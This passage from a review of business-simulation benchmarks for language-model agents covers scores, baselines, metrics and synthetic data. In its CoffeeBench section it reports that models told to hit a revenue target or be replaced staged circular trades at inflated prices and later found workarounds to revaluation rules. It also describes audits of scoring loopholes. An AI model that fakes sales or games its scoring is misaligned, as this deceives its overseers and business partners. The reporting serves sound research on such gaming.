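The rank correlation between the two benchmarks is −0.7, so models that ranked higher on one tended to rank lower on the other. Five models are too few to establish a general pattern, and the benchmarks used different harnesses. StoreBench also allows only 11 to 20 operations per half-day, so no model can get ahead by doing far more work than the others, whereas in Business Arena GPT-5.6 Sol made about 4,200 calls a run and DeepSeek V4 Pro made 740. StoreBench's ranking also changed in a separate full-year task under another harness, where Qwen3.8-Max rose from fourth of seven to second. The choice of rivals can matter too. In *ERPBench*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues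 (2026) used a simulated cereal company and found the same winner against scripted and language-model competitors on only 21 of 100 problems.

### Hand-written strategies

The researchers' reference strategies use the public tools and cannot read hidden demand or future events. The best one finished with $436,195, 2.3 times the best model's average. The other five they describe finished with $127,000 to $260,000, and even the lowest beat 12 of the 15 models.

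The best strategy, which Pan and colleagues call the "Bayesian export compounder", starts with small purchases across many combinations of product and country and updates its estimates for each as orders arrive. It then puts the proceeds into the combinations that are selling profitably, pauses those that are losing money, and sells off its remaining stock near the end of the run. It bought 52 different products, compared with seven for Gemini 3.1 Pro and eight for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reinvested more, investing 3.1 times its starting capital over the run, compared with 2.0 times for Gemini.

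These strategies make a fairer comparison than RetailBench's oracle. What they can read during a run is limited, but the people who wrote them may already have understood the arena or improved their rules over several practice runs, which would give them an advantage over a model seeing it for the first time. The result shows that $436,195 was attainable with the available tools, but a newcomer might not have reached it on the first attempt.

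The profits may also be unrealistically high. The best strategy kept 73% of its revenue after the costs of goods and delivery, equivalent to selling something for $100 that cost $27 delivered. Few wholesalers could do that across 52 products. The scripted rivals may be part of the reason, since some charge 2.5 or 3 times their costs, which leaves room for others to charge high prices too.

StoreBench also has reference strategies, one of which, a hand-written policy, scored 0.764 on average, compared with 0.700 for the best model. Simple rules that carry out every routine task can evidently compete with much more flexible agents in a simulated shop, at least when whoever writes them knows what the shop requires.

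### Tracing profits to decisions

Business Arena records each financial change, so the researchers can trace the profit on an order back to the agent's pricing and purchasing decisions and the information it had when it made them. They call this action-level attribution.

In one run by Gemini 3.5 Flash, the attribution method separates a good pricing decision from a bad one. For one product, the agent chose a suitable supplier, calculated the cost of delivery to Brazil and set a price that earned a 31.5% margin. For another, it underestimated delivery costs and lost 37 cents per dollar of revenue. The final score combines both results, while attribution distinguishes the decision worth repeating from the one that needs correcting. Pan and colleagues suggest that this information could also serve as a training signal.

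Tracing a profit to an action does not measure the action's effect. Suppose an order earns $5 and depended on the purchase, the listing and an advertisement. Removing any one of them would lose the whole $5, so crediting each with its full effect would give a total of $15. The ledger also omits losses the agent avoided by declining to buy something and better investments it never considered.

This limits what comparisons between models can show. After a tariff increase, Gemini 3.5 Flash recalculated its costs, paused sales to the United States and later reopened them on terms that passed the tariff to the buyer. An order linked to that decision earned $2,136.48. MiniMax M2.5 reopened the route without checking the new tariff and lost $34.15 on a linked order. Gemini clearly handled the change better, but the difference of about $2,171 does not measure the value of checking the tariff, because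 the two shops had different histories and orders.

### Saving and branching a run

Researchers can measure the effect of a decision more directly by returning to the moment before it and trying something else. Business Arena lets them save a run, make several copies and continue each one differently. A saved run includes the state of the market, the agent's files and the exact text the model could see. All three are necessary. For example, if the program restored the market but not the text, the agent might order goods it had already bought.

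Suppose an agent has $20,000 left on day 12 and is deciding whether to restock lamps or try kitchen scales. The researchers can save the run, continue it ten times with the agent buying lamps and ten times with it buying scales, and compare the average results on day 30. The difference estimates the effect of the choice within the simulation. They could also give the saved shop to another model to see whether it would recover from the first one's mistakes. A company archive can't support these experiments because it records only one course of events.

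Pan and colleagues used branching to search for better runs with Qwen3.8-Max-Preview. At each stage, they kept two copies of the business, continued each in three ways, and selected the best two of the six results. Selecting every five days produced a final net worth of $108,878, while selecting every day produced $93,111. The best of six independent runs, which used the same total of 180 simulated days, reached $93,268.

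They attribute the difference to delayed consequences, because the branch that looks best after one day may not be best after a month. The way stock is valued could contribute to this. Under the final scoring rule, stock bought for $10,000 is worth $8,500. If the checkpoints valued stock in the same way, daily selection would favour branches that had put off buying anything.

The evidence for the search method is thin because it comes from only one search at each interval, with a model whose ordinary runs had a standard deviation of about $51,000. The leaderboard also implies that at least one ordinary run did better than the search. Seven of the model's ten runs ended below $80,000, so the other three must have averaged more than $111,000 to produce the overall mean of $89,423. Those runs used a different harness, but the search's gain of about $15,600 looks modest by comparison. The method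 also works only where someone can rewind the business.

### Testing for shortcuts

The researchers looked for shortcuts in the simulator by running what they call mechanism ablations. They kept the market the same and changed how a scripted shopkeeper handled one part of it, such as pricing, whereas an ablation usually removes part of a system to see what it contributes. For each mechanism, they compared the intended behaviour with neglect and with a shortcut or misuse.

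The pricing test had three policies. One covered the full landed cost and adjusted its prices to competition and sales, and finished with an average of $144,069. Another kept an extreme markup and finished with $93,806. The last charged close to the purchase cost and finished with $35,697. Pan and colleagues set the better of the two bad policies to zero, which in this case was the extreme markup. The table of results therefore shows:

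- **Full-cost pricing:** $144,069 − $93,806 = +$50.3 thousand
- **Extreme markup:** $93,806 − $93,806 = 0
- **Pricing near cost:** $35,697 − $93,806 = −$58.1 thousand

A zero in this table means a profit of about $13,800 on the opening $80,000, which is what the extreme markup earned. This is a demanding baseline because the extreme markup was the better of the two alternatives. Full-cost pricing beat near-cost pricing, the other alternative, by over $108,000.

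The extreme markup attracted only 48 orders, although each was very profitable. Near-cost pricing attracted 573 orders but lost about $105 for every $100 of revenue, because the prices did not cover freight, tariffs and other costs.

The two rows use different baselines, so zero stands for quite different amounts of money in each. The baseline for tariffs is a policy that did not actively choose routes and finished with about $74,000, the same as an idle shop. The policy that took tariffs into account finished $25,900 above this baseline, and one that concentrated on the United States without considering tariffs finished $3,700 below it.

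### From shortcuts to "business intelligence"

The intended policy won in all five tests that Pan and colleagues present in their main results, and they conclude that higher scores are evidence of "stronger business intelligence". The tests support part of this conclusion by showing that the arena rewards several sensible habits and punishes some obvious ways of cheating or cutting corners. If near-cost pricing had beaten careful pricing, for example, the benchmark would have had a serious problem, and the tests would have revealed it.

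But the builders wrote both the market and the policies that succeed in it. If the program charges for freight, a policy that ignores freight will lose money. The ablations confirm that the program behaves as intended, which is closer to what the National Academies call verification than to validation. They cannot show that real buyers would respond to a markup by placing 48 orders. Selling below landed cost loses money in any market, but the size of the loss and the most profitable price depend on how buyers behave. Checking those would take real transaction records or price experiments.

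The results for all nine mechanisms that Pan and colleagues tested are also less uniform than the five examples. In the test of supplier relationships, a policy with no preferred suppliers finished with $105,382, slightly more than the $104,904 of one that paid attention to relationships. In the advertising test, small, cautious tests added $21.45 to net worth per dollar spent and blind spending added only $4.94, but the blind policy had almost six times the budget. Multiplying return by budget suggests that the blind policy added more in total, about $29 for every $21 from the cautious one. Since the final score is based on total dollars rather than return per dollar, it may have rewarded the blind spending that the researchers meant to discourage.

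The test policies were scripts, so their results do not explain why one language model beat another. A model might have done well by pricing carefully, or by making thousands of calls and avoiding fines. The ablations also cover only the shortcuts the researchers thought of.

Raghuvanshi and colleagues looked for shortcuts by auditing 756 early StoreBench runs and searching the program's code. They found, for example, that refunding 80% of a customer's money earned the same credit as a full refund. They closed each loophole, added a test to keep it closed, and wrote a policy that tries them all. That policy now scores 0.039, far below the honest trading strategies. These measures give stronger protection against known loopholes, although a model under heavy training could still find a new one.

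### What the builders leave out

Pan and colleagues list two main limits. Business Arena tests an agent's decisions, but the agent acts through structured tools, so it never has to update a live storefront, submit an offer through another company's website or manage conversations in a real inbox. On a live site, an agent could choose the right price and still fail to publish it because a page had changed or a login had expired.

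The arena also covers only cross-border trade between businesses. Running a restaurant, a repair firm or a local shop would take different skills. The builders suggest adapting the framework to other trades and connecting it to production-like systems. StoreBench runs its shop on one such system, the open-source commerce platform Medusa, which real shops can use, but it still simulates the customers, suppliers and competitors.

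## CEO-Bench, EnterpriseArena, ERPBench and CoffeeBench: companies made from rules

Four simulations from 2026 model companies that are mostly or entirely invented, unlike the shops built on sales records and listings. Formulas determine most of how customers, lenders and rivals behave. Those formulas can't be checked against a real firm's accounts, so human results and reference strategies matter even more here.

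### CEO-Bench: a software start-up

*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) puts a language model in charge of NovaMind, a fictional company that sells software by subscription. The company starts with $1 million and no customers. The score is its cash after 500 days, and a run ends early if cash falls below zero. The agent writes Python programs that call 34 tools and search a 19-table database of subscriptions, payments, advertising and support tickets. It sets prices, buys advertising and server capacity, funds product development, negotiates with large customers and posts on a simulated social network.

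The simulation represents the product by a single number, its quality. Each customer has a hidden budget and a minimum quality that rises with the price. A customer might accept a quality of 40 at $10 a month but require 70 at $25, and so would buy a product of quality 60 only at the lower price. Customers belong to 26 groups, which respond to different advertising channels. Outages and slow support make the product seem worse, and unhappy customers damage the company's reputation, so new customers arrive more slowly.

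Rivals exist only as occasional launches that raise the quality customers demand, sometimes by 20% to 50% of the general improvements the agent has made. Improvements aimed at one customer group are harder for rivals to copy. The agent also spends money faster than it earns it back, because customers pay monthly and research projects take days or weeks.

Chen and colleagues ran 16 models three times each with the same random seed, and 25 of the 48 runs ended in bankruptcy. The table shows selected results.

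| Operator | Cash at the end of the best run ($ thousand) | Bankrupt runs |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rule | 15,756 | not given |
| Claude Fable 5 | 12,630 | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11,314 | 2 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2,399 | 1 of 3 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 365 | 0 of 3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 75 | 0 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 71 | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 33 | 2 of 3 |

The other nine models finished below $65,000 even in their best runs, and four of them went bankrupt in every run. Reporting the best of three runs makes erratic models look better than they usually perform. GPT-5.6 Sol went bankrupt around day 190 in both of its other runs, so its average was about $3.8 million if a bankruptcy counts as zero.

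Some agents failed by spending too little. Claude Opus 4.7 kept cutting costs and waiting, which protected its cash but did not build a business. Others earned money and then lost it. GPT-5.5 had $6.58 million partway through a run, yet its best completed run ended with $33,260. Three of the weakest models put less of their advertising money into the best channel than if they had chosen at random, and their four-week cash forecasts were much less accurate than those of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

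The harness also made a large difference. The main harness clears the agent's history every week and keeps only its instructions and a memory file the agent can edit. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both took fewer turns per simulated day and earned less when they ran in programming harnesses instead (Claude Code and Codex, respectively).

The grader counts only cash, so payments a customer would make after day 500 add nothing to the score. Claude Opus 4.8 lost all its customers midway through its best run, and GPT-5.6 Sol had none left by day 420. Both still rank in the top three, though a real start-up with $11 million and no customers would look much less successful.

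### A simple rule that beat every model

The hand-written rule does not use most of the actions available to the agent. It keeps three fixed prices and sells to a single customer group. Each day it spends $6,000 on developing the product for that group and, from day 20, $750 on advertising to it. It does not research the market, negotiate with large customers or read social media. It still finished with 25% more cash than the best model run.

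The comparison favours the rule in two ways. Chen and colleagues chose it as the best of 24 versions, all tried on the same seed they used for the models. It also uses the simulator's table of advertising channels, which agents cannot see. An agent could probably find the best channel by trying each one, so the tuning may have helped the rule more than the table did. Still, the result shows that a company in this world can prosper without coordinating dozens of decisions, the skill the benchmark is meant to test.

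The researchers also estimate, in what they describe as a rough calculation, that a perfect company could finish with about $2.2 billion. This figure is hard to treat even as a distant target, because it assumes that the company starts all ten tiers of research project on day 1, at a total cost of $9.2 million, when it has only $1 million.

Results from a shorter, 50-day version are also difficult to interpret, because sensible investment may not pay off that quickly. In Claude Fable 5's best full-length run, cash had fallen to about $626,000 by day 30 and later grew twentyfold. No model tested in the short version finished above its opening balance, and the researchers conclude that models are weak even at short-term goals. A rule-based result for the short version would show whether a profit was possible.

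### EnterpriseArena: eleven years as a finance chief

*Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (Han, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent a narrower job in a simulation called EnterpriseArena. The agent is the chief financial officer of a consumer lender with $15 million in cash and 5,000 borrowers, and it must keep the company solvent for 132 months. Han and colleagues adapted the lender's opening documents from an annual report by the payments company PayPal. Interest rates, unemployment and stock-market figures follow real data from 2015 to 2025, with the dates disguised so that a model cannot rely on memorized data.

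Each month, the agent can make up to 20 tool calls to check its cash, read old records, study the market or run a forecast. It then either closes the books, asks for money or does nothing. Closing the books produces accurate accounts. If it doesn't close them, the agent can still see its cash balance but has to rely on scattered records and old reports for everything else.

The chance of selling new shares is

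p = market factor × 0.75ⁿ

where n is the number of earlier successful share sales. If the market factor is 60%, a company that has already sold shares twice has a 34% chance. Loans are easier to get at first, but the chance falls once debt exceeds half of equity and reaches zero at about 1.17 times equity. A successful request brings in 70% to 100% of the amount, one to six months later.

A run scores zero if cash ever falls below zero. Otherwise the grader calculates

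score = 5 × last year's revenue + cash − $5,000 × number of tool calls

| Operator | Average score ($ million) | Runs that survived | Money raised ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two finance experts | 152.2 | 100% | 207.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 78.8 | 80% | 92.4 |
| GLM-5 | 29.2 | 20% | 73.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.1 | 50% | 61.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.0 | 20% | 31.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 16.1 | 20% | 26.7 |
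| Qwen3.5-397B | 16.0 | 20% | 25.9 |
| Five other models | 0 | 0% | 0 to 11.4 |

Han and colleagues report that 16% of the runs by eleven models survived, although the average of the rates in their results table is 19%. They also stress that the small Qwen model beat one from the same family with over 40 times as many parameters, but each model had only five runs, so the difference between four survivals and one could be luck. The models date from early 2026 or before, so the results may not hold for current ones.

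Most failures came between months 40 and 60, when economic conditions worsened. In one run, GPT-5.4 examined the company carefully in the opening month and noted that lending could drain its cash, but it then dismissed that concern on the basis of an optimistic forecast and never asked for money. By month 58 it was describing its cash as a healthy $6.3 million, which was the previous month's figure. The true balance was $0.55 million, and the company failed a month later. In another run, Qwen3.5-397B made repeated forecasts but never closed the books, and asked for money only when it had $261,000 left, too late for the funds to arrive.

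The experts did much better, which Han and colleagues attribute to regular bookkeeping and well-timed fundraising. The experts closed the books in about 94% of months but averaged only one tool call every five months, so they may have read few of the resulting reports, unless their interface displayed them automatically. They also seem to be the two people who had checked the simulator's accounts, which could have taught them how it works.

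Fundraising explains the scores more simply. The ranking by score exactly matches the ranking by money raised, partly because companies that survive have longer to raise it. The score counts money from investors as cash and subtracts neither outstanding debt nor the value of the shares sold. About 90% of the experts' score was cash, and the rest implies annual revenue of only about $3 million. The published chance that a share sale succeeds also doesn't depend on how much the company asks for. An agent can therefore score well by selling as many shares as possible while markets are good, even if the lending business earns nothing. GPT-5.4 declined to raise money partly to avoid diluting the existing shareholders, which is a real concern but doesn't affect the score.

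### How an attraction model divides a market

In ERPBench, the agent runs a cereal maker that competes with rivals in the same market. Over six rounds of 30 days, it manages prices, production, raw material orders, marketing and finance for 12 products. Zhang and colleagues (a different group from RetailBench's) modelled it on ERPsim, a classroom game descended from the early management games. The score is the company's estimated value at the end, based on the dividends it could pay in future.

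The program divides customers among the firms with an attraction model of market share:

share of firm i = Aᵢ / (A₁ + A₂ + … + Aₙ)

Each A measures how appealing a firm's offer is. *A Deep Learning Representation of Spatial Interaction Model for Resilient Spatial Planning* (2024) describes an early version from 1964, in which David Huff used a shopping area's attractiveness and distance to calculate the chance that a customer would visit it. *Validating Gravity-Based Market Share Models Using Large-Scale Transactional Data* (2019) recounts how Masao Nakanishi and Lee Cooper extended the idea in 1974 by combining several features, such as price and quality, into one measure of attraction. Their model raises each feature to a power that reflects its importance and multiplies the results. RetailBench's demand model divides a category's customers in a similar way.

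Suppose three firms sell similar cereal to a market that buys 3,000 boxes a month. Each box costs €1 to make, and a firm's attraction is (12 / price)³. At €4 the attraction is 27, and at €3 it is 64. If all three charge €4, each has a third of the market and earns €3,000. The table shows what happens if the first firm cuts its price to €3.

| Prices of firms 1, 2 and 3 | Attractions | Firm 1's share | Firm 1's profit |
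|---|---|---|---|
| €4, €4, €4 | 27, 27, 27 | 33.3% | €3,000 |
| €3, €4, €4 | 64, 27, 27 | 54.2% | €3,254 |
| €3, €3, €4 | 64, 64, 27 | 41.3% | €2,477 |
| €3, €3, €3 | 64, 64, 64 | 33.3% | €2,000 |

The cut raises profit by 8% if the rivals keep their prices, but lowers it by a third if they both follow. Each rival earns more by matching the lower price than by staying at €4. Whether the agent made a good decision therefore depends on who runs the other two firms.

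The formula has two weaknesses. If every firm doubled its price, the shares would stay the same, so the builder needs a separate rule for how many people buy cereal at all. *Joint Estimation of Discrete Choice Model and Arrival Rate* (2020) adds 1 to the denominator to account for customers who buy nothing. In the example, doubling all prices from €4 to €8 would then reduce the proportion who buy from 99% to 91%. The basic model also assumes that a new firm takes customers from existing firms in proportion to their shares, but a new chocolate cereal would probably take more from other chocolate cereals than from porridge. Zhang and colleagues name the attraction model they use but do not give its formula or settings, so readers cannot judge how it handles either problem.

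### Rankings with different rivals

ERPBench gave six models the same 100 business problems in two settings. In one, each model competed against five firms that followed fixed rules. In the other, the six models competed against each other.

| Model | Average value with rule-based rivals ($ million) | Average value with model rivals ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 252.3 | 234.7 |
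| Qwen 3.7 Max | 205.9 | 187.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 186.4 | 194.8 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 181.3 | 188.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 176.8 | 174.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 169.4 | 264.0 |

The paper names no currency, so the dollar signs are only for convenience. Gemini moved from last place against rule-based rivals to first against other models. It had the lowest value of the six on 22% of the problems against rule-based rivals, and on none against other models. Its average gain of 94.5 million is too large and consistent to be luck. DeepSeek and Qwen lost value on average.

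The rankings on individual problems agreed even less, with an average rank correlation of 0.18. The same model won in both settings on 21 problems, only slightly more than the 17 or so expected if each winner were drawn at random from the six models. Some of that disagreement may be chance, because each model attempted each problem only once per setting. Repeating the rule-based setting would show how often the winner changes against the same rivals.

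Zhang and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek is better at planning alone and Gemini at responding to competitors, but they leave the cause for future work. Gemini might have tracked its rivals' prices closely, or the other models might have competed less strongly than the rule-based firms did.

A company buying an agent would therefore want to know how it performs against several kinds of rival. *CEO Arena* (2026) partly tests this by having eight models run competing companies for 500 days, with a fixed rule replacing each model in turn. The rule ranked fourth and never went bankrupt. It came from a separate search over 75 simulated worlds, which makes the comparison fairer than in CEO-Bench, where the rule was chosen on the test's own seed.

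### CoffeeBench: six firms and one score

*CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026), from researchers at the AI company Sakana AI and the accounting firm KPMG AZSA, simulates a small coffee trade. It has two farmers, two roasters and two retailers. The language model being tested runs Roaster A, and its score is the firm's net income after 90 days. Claude Sonnet 5.5 runs the other five firms.

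Every firm starts with $7,000 and can take up to 20 actions a day. Firms can message each other, make offers and agree on payment terms of up to 90 days. Green beans last 60 days and roasted beans last 21. One farm often delivers late or delivers less than was ordered, which the other firms have to learn from experience. A formula determines consumer demand. It divides most of the demand between the two retailers according to how attractive each one is, and it reduces total demand as prices rise.

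| Roaster A | Net income ($) | Standard deviation | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 15,925 | 3,541 | 52% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 14,369 | 773 | 40% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5,577 | 1,424 | 24% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 5,040 | 863 | 29% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3,559 | 583 | 28% |
| Hand-written rule | 3,163 | 3,475 | 34% |
| GLM-5.3 | 2,644 | 869 | 23% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2,471 | 24 | 18% |
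| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −210 | 1,021 | 8% |
| Idle firm | −2,806 | 0 | 0% |

These are averages of three runs, so the order of the top two is uncertain, but their lead over the rest is clear. The hand-written rule uses only information that agents can see. It sets prices from its costs and recent market prices, stocks up for a festival and pays its bills on time.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 did well largely by bargaining. It paid about $4 a kilogram for green coffee, while other models paid $5 to $7. Its profit came partly at the expense of the two farmers, who together earned about $3,100 when Sonnet ran Roaster A and $10,500 when GPT-6 Astra did. All six firms together earned $44,000 with Sonnet and $54,300 with Astra. Sugiura and colleagues point out that Sonnet could bargain this way because the farmers had only two roasters to sell to, and that it would be harder in a market with many buyers.

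In 30-day runs, five models finished in the same order whether Claude Sonnet 5.5 or the weaker Qwen3.8-Flash ran the other firms. The leaders earned much more against Qwen, with GPT-6 Astra's income rising from about $3,000 to $7,400. The order depended more on which role the models played, as Claude Opus 5.5 was the best farmer and GPT-6 Astra the best retailer.

### Sales that existed only on paper

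No model traded with the rival roaster in the main runs. Sugiura and colleagues then told both roasters in the prompt that the board would replace them unless they reached $20,000 in revenue within 30 days, that only revenue mattered, and that how to achieve it was up to them.

GPT-6 Astra, running Roaster A, proposed a circular trade, in which two firms sell each other similar goods at inflated prices so that both can report sales. When another copy of GPT-6 Astra ran Roaster B, each firm sold the other 30 kilograms of roasted coffee at $1,000 a kilogram, about 60 times the market price. Each recorded $30,000 in revenue, but neither was better off. Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused a similar proposal because it would "book revenue that has no real economic substance".

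The researchers also tried a net-income target of $8,000. A circular trade can raise reported profit too, if the accounts allow it. In one run, two roasters each sold the other a kilogram of green coffee for $12,000. The coffee each sold had cost about $7, so each recorded a profit of almost $12,000. The coffee each bought was recorded as stock worth $12,000, so its cost did not reduce profit. One roaster even turned away real orders, because roasting the expensive coffee would have counted its cost against profit.

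| Model running Roaster B | Revenue target | Profit target, stock kept at cost | Profit target, stock revalued |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 of 3 runs | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The table counts the runs with a circular trade at an inflated price. Revaluing stock at market prices at the end of the run removed most of the benefit. The two GPT-6 Astra roasters then tried another way around the rules, in which they stopped selling specialty coffee to retailers near the end and sold it to each other at the highest price the revaluation allowed.

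Adding one sentence that either warned of an outside audit or called such trades fraud stopped the inflated trades in all three runs of each version. The agents then sold real coffee below cost to raise revenue, but on average still missed the target. Three runs per condition are too few to estimate how often a model would inflate trades, and the prompt came close to inviting it. The experiment does show that the other party can prevent this kind of misconduct by refusing, which a simulation with one agent could not reveal. Vending-Bench's competing shops raise the related problem of price-fixing.

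### What a made-up company can test

The papers offer quite different evidence for judging a score:

| | Human result | Rule-based result | Real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEO-Bench | None | One tuned rule | None described |
| EnterpriseArena | Two experts | None | Opening documents and economic history |
| ERPBench | None | Rules as rivals, unranked | None described |
| CoffeeBench | None | One trading rule and an idle firm | None described |

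None of the four papers compares simulated results with those of real firms. EnterpriseArena comes closest, because experts checked that its accounts were consistent and its cash flows plausible.

One advantage of an invented company over a company archive is that its builders know every hidden number. Chen and colleagues could compare an agent's advertising with the channel that was best. These simulations are therefore good at exposing lapses in memory and planning. Mistaking last month's cash for this month's would be an error in any company, as would asking for funding a month before the cash runs out when the funding may take six months to arrive.

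It is harder to tell whether an agent's strategy was good. In CEO-Bench, Claude Fable 5 spent 88% of its development money on improvements for particular customer groups, while Grok 4.20 spent 11%. Targeting works well partly because the builders made rivals copy targeted improvements more slowly than general ones. An agent that worked this out from the data showed skill, but one that happened to prefer narrow products would earn the same reward. The builders could tell them apart by also running a version in which general improvements are harder to copy, since only an agent that learns from the data would switch to them.

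The same method could test how agents respond to delay. If EnterpriseArena's funding arrived at once and the same models still failed, the delay would not be their main problem. Chen and colleagues varied the strength of CEO-Bench's rivals and found the task much easier without them, but they tried this only with Claude Sonnet 4.6, so it is unknown whether the models' ranking would change.

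## Generated companies and simulated customers: SAP's environments and CRMArena-Pro

CoffeeBench's roasters need little more than prices, stocks and messages to trade, but an agent that does office work needs thousands of customer records, orders, emails and support cases that agree with one another. Real records are expensive and private, as the Spirit Airlines sale showed. SAP (2025), the German business-software company, notes that data in several linked tables are especially scarce. Salesforce, which offers a tool for generating customer records, argues that masking the sensitive parts of real data removes complexity and volume and can make an agent look better than it is. Many builders therefore generate the whole company and have language models play its customers.

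### How SAP's method fills an empty company

The usual way to generate business records is to fit a statistical model to a real table and draw new rows from it. *Synthesis Through Simulation* (Ghosh, 2026) describes a method from SAP that needs no real table. A language-model agent called the Generalist Populator creates the records by operating the simulated company's software, much as employees would. The agent has no access to the schema, the plan of the database's tables and links, which companies often keep confidential along with their data.

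In a simulated wholesaler, the process might go like this:

1. The agent tries to place an order for a customer who does not exist. The interface rejects the request, and the database stays as it was.
2. The agent creates the customer and orders three lamps. The program accepts the order, reduces the stock by three and issues an invoice.
3. The agent tries to return five lamps from that order. The interface rejects this because the customer bought only three.
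4. The agent returns one lamp. The program records the return, puts the lamp back in stock and refunds the customer.

After many such operations, the database contains orders, invoices and refunds that are consistent with one another, because each came from a permitted action. Ghosh reports 100% constraint satisfaction in all ten environments tested. This result follows from the design, which keeps out any record that breaks a programmed rule, and it covers only those rules. If the builders forgot to forbid returns before delivery, the database could contain such returns and still score 100%.

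The alternatives did worse. Statistical generators could not run in seven of the ten environments because those seven lacked the real data the generators need to start from. Agents that could see the schema failed in 82% of attempts in an airline environment, where the steps depend closely on one another. An agent can see from the schema that there are tables for flights, bookings and payments, but not how to create them in a workable order.

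### What a marginal fidelity of 0.88 means

Ghosh also reports an average marginal fidelity of 0.88. A column's marginal distribution is how often each value appears in it, ignoring every other column. Marginal fidelity is how closely that distribution matches a target. For a column of categories, a common formula is

marginal fidelity = 1 − ½ Σ |pₖ − qₖ|

where pₖ is the share of value k in the target and qₖ is its share in the generated data. If customers return 10% of orders in the target and 22% in the generated data, the "returned" column scores 0.88. An average of 0.88 over many columns could also mean that most are nearly perfect and a few are badly wrong.

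The meaning of a fidelity score depends as much on what the records are compared with as on the formula. *Declarative Outcome-Conformant Synthesis* (2026), a paper on generating data to a specification, describes fidelity as "not defined" when there are no source data. In the seven SAP environments without such data, the score presumably compares the records with something else, such as proportions the builders chose. A high score would then show that the agent followed the specification, but the company might still not resemble a real one.

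Even a perfect score can miss something important. Suppose a shop has 400 orders, half from each of two suppliers, and customers returned 40 of them. The real records show:

| Supplier | Kept | Returned | Return rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adler | 162 | 38 | 19% |
| Brandt | 198 | 2 | 1% |

The generated records show:

| Supplier | Kept | Returned | Return rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adler | 180 | 20 | 10% |
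| Brandt | 180 | 20 | 10% |

In both tables, each supplier has half of the orders and customers returned 10% of all orders, so the marginal fidelity is 1. Both tables would also satisfy every constraint in the wholesaler example, because each return is legal on its own. But an agent that investigates the cost of returns should identify Adler from the real records, which it could not do from the generated ones.

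Joint fidelity compares combinations of values, such as "Adler and returned". Applying the same formula to the four combinations gives 0.91, which still looks good because most orders in both tables were not returned. A builder who cares about this pattern has to check each supplier's return rate directly.

*Samyama-SDG* (2026), a paper on a data generator, measures how much such patterns can matter. The researchers trained a standard model to predict an income label, using real records, generated records, or records with each column resampled independently. They then tested it on 16,281 real records it had not seen. Their measure, AUC, is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing scores 0.5.

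| Training data | AUC on real records |
|---|---|
| Real records | 0.908 |
| Generated records | 0.882 |
| Columns resampled independently | 0.524 |

The resampled records were almost useless in this test, even though their marginal distributions were nearly right. The generated records preserved the relationship between each column and the income label, which this test depends on, but relationships between other columns could have disappeared without lowering the score much.

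### Where the patterns come from

If a simulated company isn't based on real records, someone has to add the patterns to its data. SAP's interfaces would accept either of the two supplier tables, so the agent filling the database would have to decide to make Adler's lamps break more often.

One approach is to plan the patterns in advance. *Generating a Consistent Enterprise* (2026) describes a system that generates a company's records across dozens of business systems. Its builders create correlations, such as larger accounts raising more support tickets. They also search for signs of artificial data, including numbered variants of the same name and evenly spaced timestamps.

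To look for missing patterns, they shuffle each column independently and train a classifier to distinguish the original data from the shuffled copy. With the real supplier table, shuffling would spread Adler's returns evenly between the two suppliers, and a classifier with enough orders to learn from could detect the change. With the generated table, shuffling would change almost nothing, and the classifier could only guess. The test doesn't require a real company's data for comparison, but a table in which Brandt had all the bad lamps would also pass, because the test can show only that the columns are related, not that they are related in the right way.

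Another approach is to simulate the business and keep the resulting records. *Argo-Bench* (2026) does this with a food delivery platform, whose simulated history fills 235 tables and 7.49 billion rows. Ordinary code produces the records, and a language model supplied only some fictional shop names. In such a simulation, a shortage of couriers could cause late meals, which could cause refunds, so the records would be causally linked. These links are still only as realistic as the code, as in CEO-Bench and the other invented companies. The builders keep the simulator's hidden state out of the agent's database and use it to grade the agent's answers.

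A builder who is allowed to look at real data but not copy it can generate new records from a summary. In *Synthesis Without Training* (2026), a program profiles a real dataset by measuring its distributions and relationships, and a language model uses the profile to write a second program that generates the records. The paper does not claim an advantage for data whose value lies in relationships too complex for a profile to summarise.

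Data generators are particularly weak at reproducing rare cases. *The Era by Eon Benchmark* (2026), a test of agents in a generated company, cites research in which the best generators recovered only about 40% of rare values. It also cites a finding that "child" tables, which depend on other tables as order lines depend on orders, turn out worse than the tables they depend on. Missing rare cases could make generated offices too easy, because a lot of real office work is dealing with unusual cases.

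How much of this matters depends on the task. *SynthCorp* (2026), a platform for testing data agents, treats the structure of the data as much more important than the actual values, because its tasks include finding the authoritative table and writing database queries. It still compares five general patterns in its data with four real datasets, and it plants effects for agents to uncover, such as the influence of discounts or the weather. The paper acknowledges that simulating business decisions, such as how to run a marketing campaign, would require more realistic values.

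### CRMArena-Pro's two companies

*CRMArena-Pro* (Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on customer relationship management (CRM), the software and records a company uses to handle sales and customer service. The researchers, who work at Salesforce, generated two fictional companies. One sells to other businesses and has 29,101 records, and the other sells to consumers and has 54,569. They loaded both sets of records into working Salesforce systems, so the agents query the same kind of database real companies use.

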